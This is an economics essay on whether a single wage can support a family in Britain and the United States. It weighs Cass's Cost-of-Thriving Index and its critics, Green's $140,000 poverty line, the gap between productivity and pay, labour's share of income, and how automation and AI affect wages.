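Living on one wage is only partly traditional in Britain. A man's wage was the largest source of income for most working families well before factories spread, so dependence on male earnings is older than many histories suggest. But few families relied on that wage alone for their whole lives. Many could not, because the father died early. About 16% of working-class children in England lost their father before they were 14. Horrell and Humphries cite an estimate that women headed about 20% of families in early industrial Britain, counting wives whose husbands were in the army, in prison or away looking for work.

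The claim is weaker for the United States, where the most traditional arrangement was for husbands and wives to work together on a farm. The male-breadwinner family was the majority type for about 40 years, and dual-earner couples have now predominated for longer. Even at its peak, the male-breadwinner family did not account for most households. In 1950, about 21% of American households had no married couple, so if 57% of couples had a male breadwinner, they made up roughly 45% of all households.

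Tens of millions of Americans grew up in one-wage families, so calling such families a myth goes too far. Fully counting the income from sewing and lodgers would not make most of those couples equal earners. Sceptics have a better case if they mean that one wage seldom supported a family comfortably. In the British budgets, men in only a few occupations earned enough to pay for their family's food and housing. This became easier for miners over time. For most other groups, Horrell and Humphries find little sign that men's earnings rose relative to the number of people they had to support, even as families came to rely more on those earnings.

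It is harder to say whether working families after 1700 needed a second income, because their idea of a decent life was changing. Horrell and colleagues apply an absolute standard by pricing the same respectability basket in every century. But from the mid-seventeenth century, English families began to buy tea, sugar, coffee, tobacco, china, cotton clothes, curtains and mirrors. These goods gradually became necessities, and few people would still have been satisfied with the old basket. A labourer in 1800 could therefore earn enough to keep his family respectable by the standard of 1600 while his wife took paid work to buy things the basket leaves out.

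## Whether one wage buys a family more or less than it used to

An American man whose pay has kept up with prices since 1985 is in a similar position to the labourer who in 1800 could afford the basket of 1600. If the American's family wanted only what families bought in 1985, his wage would go at least as far as his father's did. Oren Cass, chief economist of the think tank American Compass, thinks this is the wrong comparison because a family has to live in the present. His critics dispute both his arithmetic and the question he asks.

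### The Cost-of-Thriving Index

Cass's index is the number of weeks a typical man has to work to pay for five things that a middle-class family of four needs in a year:

weeks of work = yearly cost of the five items / a man's median weekly pay

The 2023 edition (American Compass, 2023) uses the median wage of men aged 25 or over who work full-time. Food costs come from two government meal plans, one low-cost and one moderate. Housing is the rent of a modest three-bedroom home in Raleigh, North Carolina, where rents are close to the national median. Health care is the average premium for a family plan through an employer, and transport is the cost of driving one car 15,000 miles. College is half the yearly cost of a public university, because parents who save that much each year for 16 years can send two children.

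The five items in Cass's index cost $17,587 in 1985, when the median man earned $443 a week, so he needed 39.7 weeks' pay to buy them. In 2022 they cost $75,732 and he earned $1,219 a week, so he needed 62.1 weeks' pay. A year's pay therefore went from about 12 weeks more than he needed to about 10 weeks less. Dividing 52 by the number of weeks needed gives a crude coverage ratio, which fell from 1.31 to 0.84. The ratio is crude because Cass leaves out tax and everything a family buys beyond the five items, such as clothes and phones.

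Men with only a high-school education did worse, needing 80.1 weeks, up from 43.2. A woman on the median full-time wage could not have paid for the five items even in 1985, when she would have needed 59.4 weeks. By 2022 she needed 75.6 weeks, but the rise was smaller than the men's because women's pay grew faster.

Cass doesn't dispute that pay has kept up with inflation. Consumer prices rose 172% over the period, and the median man's pay rose 175%. But he argues that a family can't go on driving a 1985 car and receiving 1985 medical care, and that it would no longer be middle class if it did. In a talk published by American Compass, he notes that the official price index for new cars showed no increase from 1996 to 2018, while the sticker price of a basic Dodge minivan rose by about $8,000. Statisticians attributed the increase to improvements in the van, but a family that needs a minivan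 still has to pay the extra $8,000.

American Compass also put the question to about 1,000 parents, telling them that young men earned roughly the same in 2019 as in 1969 after inflation. Of those with an opinion, 74% called this a big problem and agreed that nobody should have to be satisfied with a standard of living from 50 years earlier. The earnings claim is contested. Winship estimates in *Behind the Scenes with Oren Cass, Policy-Based Evidence Maker* that young men's median earnings rose by 24% to 40% between 1973 and 2024. Parents who reject the living standards of 1969 may also disagree that these five items are the right basket for today.

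### Which corrections fix errors

The most thorough critique comes from Winship and Horpedahl (2023), in *The Cost of Thriving Has Fallen*. Scott Winship works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and Jeremy Horpedahl is an economist at the University of Central Arkansas. They revise the index in stages. The table gives their results, with one combination of their figures and Cass's in the last row:

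| Version of the index | Weeks in 1985 | Weeks in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cass | 39.7 | 62.1 |
| Corrected costs | 31.4 | 41.7 |
| Corrected costs, adjusted for quality | 37.9 | 41.7 |
| Corrected costs, adjusted for quality, plus federal tax | 46.4 | 44.8 |
| Corrected costs plus federal tax, no quality adjustment | 39.9 | 44.8 |
| As in the row above, but with Cass's rent and car costs | 45.3 | 53.2 |

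The biggest correction concerns health insurance. Cass counts the whole premium, $22,463 in 2022, as a family expense. Employers pay most of it, and Cass doesn't count their share as part of the man's pay, so he deducts money the man never received. Winship and Horpedahl count only the employee's share, which was 29% of the premium, or $6,514, and add the medical bills that insurance doesn't cover, which Cass omits. These changes cut the cost of health care in 2022 from 18 weeks of work to 8.

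This is a plain error. Adding the employer's share to the man's pay, with the rest of Cass's 2022 calculation unchanged, lowers the result from 62.1 weeks to 49.6, which is less than a year. Cass's figure is more accurate for a family that has to buy its own insurance without a subsidy, but most working families don't have to.

Cass also uses the list price of college, but the price students pay after grants would clearly be a better measure. In the 2022–23 academic year, the published price of tuition, room and board at public universities averaged $23,250, but students paid an average of $14,560 after grants.

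The corrections for houses and cars are more debatable. Winship and Horpedahl count the rent that homeowners avoid as income, which offsets their mortgage interest, property tax and repairs. They make a similar deduction for the usefulness of owning a car. Government statisticians also count avoided rent as income, which is reasonable for measuring living standards. But a young couple without a house gets no such income, and owning a useful car doesn't give a family money for petrol. If we keep Cass's rent and car costs and accept the other corrections, the index before tax rises by 13 weeks, from 36.8 to 50.2, compared with a rise of 10 weeks in Winship and Horpedahl's version and 22 in Cass's.

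Winship and Horpedahl next adjust for quality. Cars are safer than in 1985 and medicine is better, so part of the extra spending buys better quality. They take the 2022 costs of food, transport and health care and use official price indexes to estimate what the same quality would have cost in 1985. This raises the 1985 figure from 31.4 weeks to 37.9 and leaves the 2022 figure unchanged. Half of the change comes from health care, whose 1985 cost rises from $920 to $2,345. No ordinary family in 1985 faced the larger bill, and some of the treatments it includes did not exist then. The adjustment helps to show how much better off the later family is, but not whether a man's pay covers his family's bills, which was Cass's question.

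Leaving out tax, however, was a real flaw. In 1985 a sole earner on the median wage paid $2,158 in federal income tax and $1,602 in payroll tax. By 2022 the payroll tax had reached $4,382, but the child tax credit cancelled his income tax and paid him another $646. His total tax was about $3,700 in both years, although his pay had almost tripled. He therefore worked 8.5 weeks to pay it in 1985 and only 3 in 2022.

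With tax included, Winship and Horpedahl's preferred index falls by 1.6 weeks, the basis for their claim that thriving has become cheaper. Without the quality adjustment, the index rises by about five weeks even after tax. The last row of the table seems the fairest version for Cass's own question, and it rises by eight weeks. In that version, a man earning the median wage could pay for the five items and his federal taxes in 1985 with almost seven weeks to spare, but in 2022 he fell about a week short. His wage covered less of these costs than before, but the decline was about a third as large as Cass calculated.

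Winship and Horpedahl find a larger improvement, from 56.2 weeks to 48.7, when they include women and younger workers. This result is useful if either partner might be the earner, but it doesn't show that a man's pay goes further. Cass chose men because he wanted to follow the traditional breadwinner over time.

In the end the two critics would rather drop the five items and adjust pay for inflation in the ordinary way:

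change in real pay = (pay in 2022 / pay in 1985) / (prices in 2022 / prices in 1985) − 1

Pay was 2.75 times as high in 2022. Prices were 2.31 times as high by their preferred index, which covers nearly everything consumers buy, so real pay rose 19%, or 34% after federal tax. Real pay before tax rose only 1% by the consumer price index that Cass cites, partly because that index makes less allowance for shoppers who switch to cheaper substitutes.

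Cass's items make up just over half of consumer spending. Their prices rose 192% from 1985 to 2019, while the prices of everything else rose 85% overall and those of recreation and communication fell. An index limited to Cass's items will exaggerate the squeeze on family budgets, because money saved on clothes and electronics can go toward rent.

Cass had already answered some critics in March 2020, though Cafe Hayek's *On Oren Cass’s Response to (Some of) His Critics* (2020) complained that he had ignored Winship, his most detailed critic. In the talk, Cass agrees that material living standards have risen and offers his index as a supplement to inflation statistics. He asks why the test should be whether a man today can support a family at the standard of 1969 rather than that of 1769. That is a good argument for letting the basket change over time, but it doesn't justify counting the employer's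 share of the premium as a cost to the worker. Cass also said that, as far as he knew, nothing was wrong with his data or calculations, which is hard to accept.

Horpedahl has since extended the index using Cass's method, which he still considers flawed. In *Are Americans Thriving Under Trump?* (Economist Writing Every Day, April 2026), he put the index at 65 weeks for 2025, slightly better than in 2024 but worse than in 2022. From 2022 to 2025, the median man's pay rose about 4% after inflation. Both figures can be correct because the costs Cass tracks again rose faster than other prices.

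### The $140,000 poverty line

In November 2025, the Wall Street strategist Michael Green made the more drastic claim that the American poverty line for a family of four should be $140,000, not the official figure of about $31,200. The official line, he wrote in *The Valley of Death* (Green, 2025), means that "we are measuring starvation" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Officials in the 1960s had calculated it by multiplying the cost of a minimal diet by three, because food took about a third of a family's spending. Green argued that the multiplier should now be about 16, because food at home takes only 5% to 7% of spending.

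The arithmetic doesn't quite work, because a third of $31,200 is $10,400, and 16 times that is $166,400. *The $140,000 Question*, an essay on the affair, calculates a multiplier of 7.8 if restaurant meals count as food, which would put the line near $81,000.

A more accurate multiplier would not fix Green's method. Suppose a family spends $30,000, including $10,000 on food, so the multiplier is three. If its income doubles and it spends $60,000, still including $10,000 on food, the multiplier rises to six. Green's poverty line then doubles, even though the family is much richer and prices have not risen. Multiplying food spending by the ratio of total spending to food spending gives roughly total spending, so the method defines poverty as spending less than a typical family.

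Green also had a household budget that came to nearly the same amount, $136,498, and he described its figures as conservative national averages. Winship's *Apocalypse Not* credits an X user with discovering that they came from the MIT Living Wage Calculator's page for Essex County, New Jersey. The county includes Newark and its wealthy suburbs, and its three-bedroom rents are higher than those in 94% of the areas the government lists. The budget included $32,773 for childcare, based on the price of day-care centres, which look after only 37% of American children under five who have not started school. Married parents as a whole, including those with older children, spent an average of $1,704 a year on childcare.

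In a follow-up, Green conceded that Essex County was expensive and suggested Lynchburg, Virginia, as more typical. Economist Writing Every Day's *Poverty Lines Are Hard to Define* (2025) reports that the same calculator put the required income in Lynchburg at $93,755 for two working parents and two children, including $12,544 for childcare. According to Reason's *The Poverty Line Isn't a Vibe* (2025), Green then said that the accuracy of the $140,000 figure had not been the point. He maintained that families well above the official poverty line are struggling, and that those earning between $40,000 and $100,000 lose benefits faster than their wages rise.

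He is right that such families exist, but they are a minority of married parents. United Way, a charity network, publishes county budgets for basic survival that are close to the MIT figures, and 80% of married couples with children have enough income to meet them, compared with 25% of single mothers. Horpedahl used an Atlanta Fed calculator to check how a Lynchburg couple with two small children would lose benefits as their income rose. At $63,000 the couple was no better off than at $40,000, because tax credits and food aid had shrunk or stopped. At $100,000 it was about $20,000 better off, although Green had claimed it would be worse off.

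Even in Essex County, $140,000 was too high a figure for a couple with one parent working and the other at home. The MIT calculator put the required income for such a family at about $96,000.

### Living as families did in 1963

Green had also written that a family now needs two incomes for the standard of living that one used to provide. Many readers who accepted that his figures were wrong still agreed with this. Matthew Yglesias disputed it in Slow Boring's *You can afford a tradlife*, arguing that single-earner families have become rarer because Americans have become richer. A couple now gives up a good salary if the wife stays at home, whereas in the past she could have earned very little. "Nothing is stopping a typical married American couple from accepting 1960s material conditions," he writes. Deseret News' *You shouldn’t need Ballerina Farm money to put family first* (2025) quotes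 his description of those conditions, which include a small house, few restaurant meals and no holidays by plane.

According to Matt Bruenig's *Why Do People Feel Like They Are Falling Behind* (People's Policy Project, 2025), the median family income of married men who work full-time, after inflation, rose from $58,668 in 1963 to $151,150 in 2024. In Jacobin's *Why Americans Feel Like They're Falling Behind* (2025), he calculates that the man's own pay made up 81% of family income in 1963 and 55% in 2024, or about $47,500 and $83,000. One man's pay today therefore buys roughly 40% more than the whole family's income did in 1963. But if his wife stays at home, the couple has little more than half the income of the typical family in this group.

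Bruenig compares this to a society that moves from a 20-hour week to a 40-hour week. Anyone who stays at 20 hours can no longer afford a normal life, even though their hourly pay has not fallen. On this view, Cass and Green describe a real problem but wrongly blame it on falling wages. Yglesias adds that an accurate diagnosis makes the problem harder to fix. Higher pay would make up for a fall in wages, but it can't close a gap that exists because other couples have two wages.

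Normal housing is larger and better equipped than it was in 1950. A typical new house that year had about 1,000 square feet, and the census found that roughly a third of American homes lacked complete plumbing. Winship and Horpedahl report that the median new single-family house grew from about 1,600 square feet in 1985 to almost 2,300 in 2021. Over the same period, the share of new houses with air conditioning rose from 70% to 96%. In the Northeast it rose from 42% to 89%, so the move to hotter states doesn't explain the increase.

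However, a couple who would happily live as people did in 1963 may not be able to buy that life. *The $140,000 Question* agrees with Green that much of what families bought then is now illegal to sell, which is partly true. Manufacturers cannot sell new cars without modern safety equipment, and no insurer offers a cheap plan limited to the treatments of 1963. Small old houses are legal and many remain, but those near good jobs can be expensive because of the land. Couples can still save on restaurants, flights and floor space, so Yglesias is right that many could manage on one income if they wanted to. But they would save less than the difference between the two ways of life suggests, because they would still have to pay for modern medicine, a modern car and land at today's prices.

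### One median wage against a 2025 budget

Winship itemises the MIT calculator's budgets for two working parents with two children in Essex County and in Montgomery County, Alabama, where income per person is close to the median for American counties. Without childcare and tax, these budgets give a fair approximation of what a family with one parent at home has to buy, which comes to $69,192 a year in Montgomery County and $85,236 in Essex County. Most of the difference is rent, which is $12,707 in Montgomery County and $23,267 in Essex County.

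For the earner, take the median man aged 25 or over who works full-time. His pay was $1,219 a week in 2022. Prices have since risen about 10%, and Horpedahl's update adds 4% on top of that, so in 2025 he earned roughly $72,500. Payroll tax takes about $5,500. Under the 2025 rules the child tax credit cancels almost all his federal income tax, which leaves $67,000. The table also includes the median woman who works full-time, whose pay Horpedahl gives as $61,020, and Bruenig's married man:

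| Sole earner | Pay | After federal tax | C, Montgomery County | C, Essex County |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median woman | $61,000 | $58,000 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Median man, 25 or over | $72,500 | $67,000 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Median married man | $83,000 | $75,000 | 1.09 | 0.88 |

State income tax would lower these ratios by a few hundredths. Married men earn more than other men partly because they are older on average, so a couple with small children may be nearer the middle row or below it.

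The table also assumes the same pay in both counties, which makes Montgomery County, the cheaper one, look better than it should. Married parents' median income is 12% below the national figure in Montgomery County and 31% above it in Essex County. If the median man's pay differed by as much, C would be about 0.87 in Montgomery County and 1.0 in Essex County. This adjustment probably overstates what he would gain by moving to Essex County, because the counties have different mixes of jobs and of two-earner couples. But low rents often go with low wages. In Cass's state rankings for 2021, West Virginia had the cheapest housing in the country but also the worst index, at 79 weeks, because its pay was the lowest.

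Winship objects that the calculator treats average spending on toys, pets, furniture and entertainment as a minimum. His own budget for an ordinary county leaves out most of the entertainment and comes to about $66,000 before childcare and tax, which the median man's pay just covers. He thinks even that is too high for a measure of need. Trimming the budget would not be enough in Essex County, where the median man would be about $18,000 short. The budget there for everything outside food, housing, transport and health care, including clothes, furniture, phones and entertainment, is only about $22,000.

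In Montgomery County, a raise of about 4% would bring the median man's C to 1 before state tax. In Essex County, the median man would need a raise of about 32%, which would take 14 years if his pay grew 2% a year faster than the cost of the basket. It could take longer, because the calculator bases several costs on what families spend, which tends to rise with pay.

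## Whether productivity growth reaches the typical worker's pay

The median man in Essex County would wait 14 years if his pay outgrew his costs by 2% a year, about as fast as American output per hour has grown over the long run. But since 1979, typical pay has outgrown consumer prices by only about 0.6% a year. At that rate he would wait 44 years.

An AI boom might still help the typical worker, even though his pay has grown slowly. Pay can grow more slowly than productivity every year and still speed up whenever productivity growth does.

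### Pay and productivity since 1948

The best-known comparison is the Economic Policy Institute's *The Productivity–Pay Gap* (2026), which uses two indexes, both set to 100 at the start of 1948. One is output per hour in the whole economy after subtracting depreciation. The other is the average hourly wages and benefits of production and nonsupervisory workers, who make up about 80% of the private-sector workforce. Because this group excludes executives, the institute uses its average pay as a stand-in for typical pay.

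| Period | Output per hour | Per year | Typical pay | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1948 to late 1979 | +117% | 2.5% | +91% | 2.1% |
| Late 1979 to mid-1995 | +18% | 1.1% | −2% | −0.1% |
| Mid-1995 to early 2026 | +64% | 1.6% | +36% | 1.0% |

From late 1979 to early 2026, output per hour rose 93% and typical pay rose 34%. If one partner earns 60% of a couple's income and the other earns 40%, the main earner needs a 67% raise to replace the second income. If typical pay had grown as fast as output per hour, the main earner's raise would have been more than enough.

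Pay had already fallen somewhat behind productivity by early 1973, when output per hour was up 115% and pay was up 94%, though EPI describes the two as growing "in lock step" until the 1970s. The gap has not widened steadily since then. From late 2012 to late 2019, output per hour rose 10% and typical pay rose 9%.

### How the choice of measure changes the gap

Other researchers get a smaller gap from much the same data. The table compares EPI's indexes with those in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), which cover the business sector.

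| Measure | Growth from 2017 to early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output per hour, businesses, before depreciation | 19.9% |
| Output per hour, whole economy, after depreciation (EPI) | 16.3% |
| Average hourly compensation, businesses, adjusted for output prices | 13.9% |
| Average hourly compensation, businesses, adjusted for consumer prices | 10.4% |
| Production workers' hourly compensation, adjusted for consumer prices (EPI) | 9.7% |

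The gap between the first and last rows is about 10 percentage points. It shrinks to 6 points when measured with output prices and the pay of everyone in the business sector. Most of the difference comes from the price index, because consumer prices rose faster than output prices. Using the pay of production workers instead of all workers barely changes the gap, so the best-paid employees can't have pulled far ahead of the rest since 2017.

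Stansbury and Summers find that median compensation has lagged behind productivity since 1973, but average compensation has lagged only since 2000. Between those years, average pay roughly kept up with productivity, but the gains did not fully reach the typical worker.

Measured pay growth also depends on whether benefits are counted. From 1985 to 2022, EPI's measure of typical pay rose 30%. The median full-time man's weekly wage, which Cass and his critics debated, rose 1% or 19% over the same period, depending on the price index. EPI's figure is higher partly because it includes benefits such as health insurance and partly because it includes women, whose pay grew faster.

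For a family that wants to live on one job, the relevant measure of pay is one person's cash wage, adjusted for consumer prices. The gap between productivity and pay is larger by this measure.

### Does faster productivity growth still raise pay?

If weaker unions take one percentage point a year off pay growth regardless of productivity, pay stands still when productivity grows 1% a year. When productivity grows 3%, pay grows 2%. The gap between pay and productivity widens just as fast in both cases, but workers do much better in the second. Stansbury and Summers, in *link between US pay and productivity*, call this one-for-one response of pay growth to productivity growth "strong linkage". At the other extreme, faster productivity growth would not raise pay at all.

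To find out where the United States lies between these extremes, they look at swings in productivity growth over several years. Simplified, their regression is:

growth in pay = a + b × growth in productivity + effect of unemployment

Typical workers get all of any extra productivity growth if b is 1 and none if b is 0. The constant, a, captures whatever steadily pushes pay up or down, so pay can fall behind productivity for decades even if b is 1.

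The regression has to control for unemployment because a recession can distort both series. In the second quarter of 2020, EPI's index of typical pay rose 5% and output per hour rose 3.5%. The pandemic had put millions of low-paid people out of work, which raised the average pay and output of those who still had jobs.

Stansbury and Summers found that from 1973 to 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth was associated with an extra 0.7 to 1 points of growth in median and average pay. For production workers, the group EPI follows, they estimated 0.4 to 0.7 points.

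These estimates make a large difference to the couple earning 60 and 40. Since 1979, productivity has grown 1.4% a year and typical pay 0.6%. The table shows what would happen if productivity growth rose to 3% and nothing else changed:

| Value of b | Growth in typical pay | Years until pay has risen 67% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6% | 81 |
| 0.4 | 1.3% | 41 |
| 0.7 | 1.7% | 30 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 24 |

A productivity boom would clearly help the couple. But even with a b of 1, they would wait 24 years, compared with 17 if pay grew as fast as productivity, because whatever has held pay down since 1979 would continue to do so.

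The evidence for this is limited because 43 years of data contain only about 14 separate three-year periods, none of which had the kind of growth Bezos expects. Causation could also run from pay to productivity, since employers who struggle to hire have to raise wages and may also buy labour-saving machines. In its reply to the paper, EPI reported that minor changes in how the regression treats unemployment substantially weakened some of the results. It accused Stansbury and Summers of making "oversized claims about the role of productivity".

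American Experiment's *Productivity and pay are linked* goes too far in the other direction. It cites the paper's regression to argue that productivity growth still raises workers' pay, and that the lag in pay largely disappears in a proper analysis. The paper supports the first claim but not the second, since its abstract says that median compensation has "diverged starkly" from productivity.

Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology caused the divergence. If it did, pay should have fallen behind faster when productivity was growing quickly. They found no substantial tendency for the labour share, or for the gap between average and median pay, to move with productivity growth, which is evidence against technology as the sole cause. But the test would not detect a technology that shifted income from workers to owners while adding little to output, because such a technology would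 hardly affect productivity growth.

AI could also affect pay differently from earlier technology. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a comment on the paper, agrees that past productivity growth had no close link to rising inequality, but says "not yet" rather than "no", leaving open that a link could emerge. This seems right, because the regression shows how pay responded when computers and better management raised output per hour. If AI can do most of a worker's job, employers may have less reason to share the gain with that worker.

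The link between productivity and pay also seems to vary between countries. In *Productivity and Pay in the US and Canada*, Greenspon, Stansbury and Summers (2021) find that it is stronger in the United States than in Canada. They tentatively conclude that faster productivity growth tends to raise middle-class incomes, particularly in large economies that trade relatively little. A productivity boom may therefore help middle-class workers less in smaller countries than in the United States.

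Recent figures are less encouraging. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose 2.2%, while average hourly compensation fell 0.1% after inflation. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the next quarter, while labour costs per unit of output fell 0.7%. Together these figures imply that hourly compensation grew at a rate of about 2.9%. Consumer prices rose at a rate of 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), so average hourly compensation after inflation grew less than a quarter as fast as productivity. A few quarters are too little evidence to outweigh 43 years of data, but so far the latest productivity growth has raised pay very little.

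### The falling labour share

*A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) reports that labour's share of business income fell from 63.9% at the start of 2000 to 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026 and 52.8% in the second, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. The share had stayed between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). If it were still 63.9%, workers would earn 21% more an hour on average for the same output.

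Another official measure shows a similar pattern. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' wages and benefits came to 49.6% of gross domestic income, the total that people and companies earn from production in the country. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) predicts that 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half. The figure is lower than the 52.8% partly because it leaves out the self-employed, whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics includes by assuming that they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector. Nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay for work and how much is profit, so the level of the labour share is less certain than a figure given to one decimal place implies.

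Since 2000, typical pay in EPI's series has fallen about 16% relative to output per hour, and the official labour share has fallen by the same proportion. The two series cover different parts of the economy, so the close match is partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that income has recently shifted from typical workers more to owners of capital than to better-paid workers.

EPI blames policy for almost the whole gap. EPI's *The widening productivity-pay gap* lists globalisation on terms that suited corporations, a declining minimum wage, weaker unions, tax cuts for high earners and governments that tolerated needless unemployment. These changes weakened workers' bargaining power, and many of them began around 1979, when typical pay stopped growing. But the labour share stayed within its post-war range for another two decades, so the policies of the 1980s explain growing inequality among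 workers better than they explain the shift of income from workers to owners. Greenspon and colleagues find that rising pay inequality and a falling labour share made typical pay lag behind productivity in Canada too, so US policy can't be the only cause.

Market power may also keep productivity growth from reaching workers' pay. If a few firms come to dominate an industry, they can charge more without paying their workers more. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI might increase such dominance, because some researchers think earlier high-tech advances did. He expects the gains to spread widely if competition instead makes AI cheap and available everywhere. Automation can also lower the labour share directly by taking over tasks that people were paid to do.

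AI can't have caused much of the decline in workers' share of income so far, because most of it came before companies used AI widely. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*).

In the short run, the labour share also depends on prices:

labour share = hourly compensation / (output per hour × price of output)

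Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, hourly compensation in the business sector rose 1.2%, output per hour 0.4% and output prices 3.0%. The labour share therefore fell by about 2% of its level, almost entirely because prices rose faster than pay. Workers could recover that loss quickly if wages caught up. The much larger fall since 2000 has lasted too long to be explained by a temporary lag between wages and prices.

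### If output per hour doubles

Suppose output is $60 an hour, labour gets 60% of it, and typical pay is 0.8 of average pay. The typical worker then earns $28.80 an hour. Over the next few decades, output per hour doubles to $120, but the labour share falls to 50% and typical pay to 0.7 of the average. Typical pay becomes:

$120 × 0.5 × 0.7 = $42

That is a rise of 46%. The couple earning 60 and 40 needs a 67% rise, to $48 an hour, to live on one job. If the second job costs 10 in childcare, travel and tax, the couple needs a 50% rise, which is still slightly more than 46%.

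If only the labour share had fallen, typical pay would have reached $48 ($50 × 0.96). If only the gap between typical and average pay had widened, it would have reached $50.40. In either case, one job would still have been enough for the couple. With both losses, output per hour has to rise 129% before one job is enough, or the couple has to wait about seven more years for pay to grow another 14% at 2% a year.

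These assumptions are not especially pessimistic. Typical pay falls 27% relative to output per hour in the example, compared with a 31% fall since 1979 in EPI's series.

### Did women's entry into paid work halve wages?

Others blame the lag in pay on wives taking jobs. They argue that this doubled the supply of workers and halved the pay for each job, so couples now need two earners to bring home what one used to. If this were true, couples could restore the old wage by having one partner leave paid work.

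In EPI's series, typical hourly pay is now about 2.5 times what it was in 1948. If women's entry into the workforce had halved that pay, it would have risen about fivefold without their entry, yet output per hour rose only about fourfold. With fewer workers, output per hour could also have grown faster for a while, because each worker would have had more machinery to work with, but this effect could not have lasted 75 years.

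Contrary to the argument's premise, employers do not have a fixed sum to spend on wages. New workers produce goods and services that firms can sell, and they spend what they earn. A mother who takes a job may also start paying for childcare and restaurant meals, which creates work for others.

Extra workers do lower pay at first, because they have to share the existing machines and buildings. In a standard model in which capital earns a third of income, hourly pay changes in proportion to

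(capital / hours worked)^(1/3)

If hours worked double and capital stays the same, pay falls by 21%. The return on capital rises by 59%, which gives firms a strong reason to invest. Once they have doubled their capital too, pay returns to its original level.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and David Lyle compared pay across US states in *Women, War, and Wages* (2004) to estimate how an increase in women workers affected wages. During the Second World War, between 41% and 54% of eligible men served in the armed forces, depending on the state. In 1950, women worked more in the states that had sent more men than in other states, a difference that had not existed in 1940. The war had drawn women into jobs, and some stayed.

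A 10% increase in women's work relative to men's lowered women's pay by about 7% and men's by 3% to 5%, so a family with one earner in 1950 lost some income when other men's wives took jobs. Men with a high-school education lost more than college graduates, probably because women more often competed with them for jobs. These effects are larger than the simple model predicts, since 10% more work by women adds much less than 10% to the whole workforce.

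Even so, the estimates don't imply that men's wages halved. Extrapolated far beyond the range of the data, they suggest that doubling women's work would lower men's pay by 20% to 30% and women's by about 40%. Those are short-run effects, before firms have had time to build more offices and factories, and a comparison of states soon after the war doesn't show what happened over the following decades. Women's pay later grew faster than men's even as more women took jobs, so employers' demand for their work must have grown too.

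The same estimates give a rough idea of what would happen if second earners left the workforce, as Bezos told Fox News they would. If women reduced their paid work by a tenth, men's pay might rise by 3% to 5%, far less than the 67% that the couple earning 60 and 40 needs. Firms would also invest less because they would have fewer workers to use their equipment, so part of the raise would disappear over time.

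## What automation and AI do to output, jobs and wages

An influx of workers lowers pay only until firms have bought more machines for them to use, provided that every machine needs a worker. But a welding robot does the welder's job, and AI can now do much of what junior programmers and analysts do. If machines take over enough work, investment may stop raising the demand for workers, in which case the labour shortage Bezos predicts would never arrive.

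### How output can rise while pay falls

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) divides production into tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, only some of which machines can do. When engineers automate another task, the people who did it lose that work, which is called the displacement effect. But the product also becomes cheaper to make. Customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, so firms need more people for the tasks that machines can't do. This productivity effect can outweigh displacement if the machine is much cheaper than the workers it replaces, but it is small if the machine costs almost as much.

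Technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls this the reinstatement effect. In the paper's model, it always raises both the demand for workers and labour's share of income.

Suppose output is $60 an hour and people do 60% of the tasks. In the simplest version of the model, each task accounts for the same share of costs, so labour gets 60% of income and average pay is $36. Machines cost two-thirds as much as workers for the same task. An invention then lets them take over a sixth of the tasks that people do:

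| | Output per hour | Labour share | Average pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invention | $60.00 | 60% | $36.00 |
| Just after it | $61.20 | 50% | $30.60 |
| Once firms have built more machines | $78.10 | 50% | $39.00 |

Just after the invention, the country has no more machines than before. Firms spread them over more tasks, and the displaced workers crowd into the tasks that remain. Output rises 2% and pay falls 15%. But the return on each machine rises 28%, so firms build more of them until the return is back to normal. By then output is 30% higher and pay is 8% higher than before the invention. Workers get about a sixth of the extra income.

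Better machines would do workers less harm. If they cost a tenth as much as workers, output would rise 23% and pay 3%, even before firms built more of them. New tasks would help too. If they brought labour's share back to 60% at the final level of output, average pay would be about $47, 30% more than at the start.

Acemoglu and Restrepo apply the model to industry data and attribute the slower growth of American employment in the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. On their account, employment grew more slowly partly because new technology raised productivity too little, which gives some support to Bezos's view. But they infer displacement from changes in labour's share of income within industries. If firms gained market power and kept more of their industry's income, they could mistake that for automation.

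### What industrial robots did

The effects of robots are easier to isolate, because robots work without an operator and the robotics industry counts them. The United States added about one robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare local labour markets (commuting zones) by how many of their people worked in industries that later adopted robots. American firms might have bought robots because of local problems that also reduced employment, so Acemoglu and Restrepo measure each industry's progress in robotics by its adoption of robots in European countries that were ahead of the United States.

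In an average zone, the extra robots lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with a zone that had no exposure. That is a loss of about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops and construction that disappeared because factory workers had less to spend. The most exposed zones had followed a similar path to other zones from 1970 to 1990, before robots spread. Other machinery and information technology did not have these negative effects, which supports the idea that taking over workers' tasks differs from giving workers better tools.

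Comparing places can't give the national effect, because a robot in Michigan also makes cars cheaper in Texas. Acemoglu and Restrepo use their model to add these benefits, which shrinks the loss to 0.2 percentage points of employment (3.3 jobs per robot) and 0.42% of wages. The national figures depend much more on theory than the local ones do. For a man earning the median of $72,500, a 0.42% loss is about $300 a year, so robots can't explain much of the gap between productivity and typical pay.

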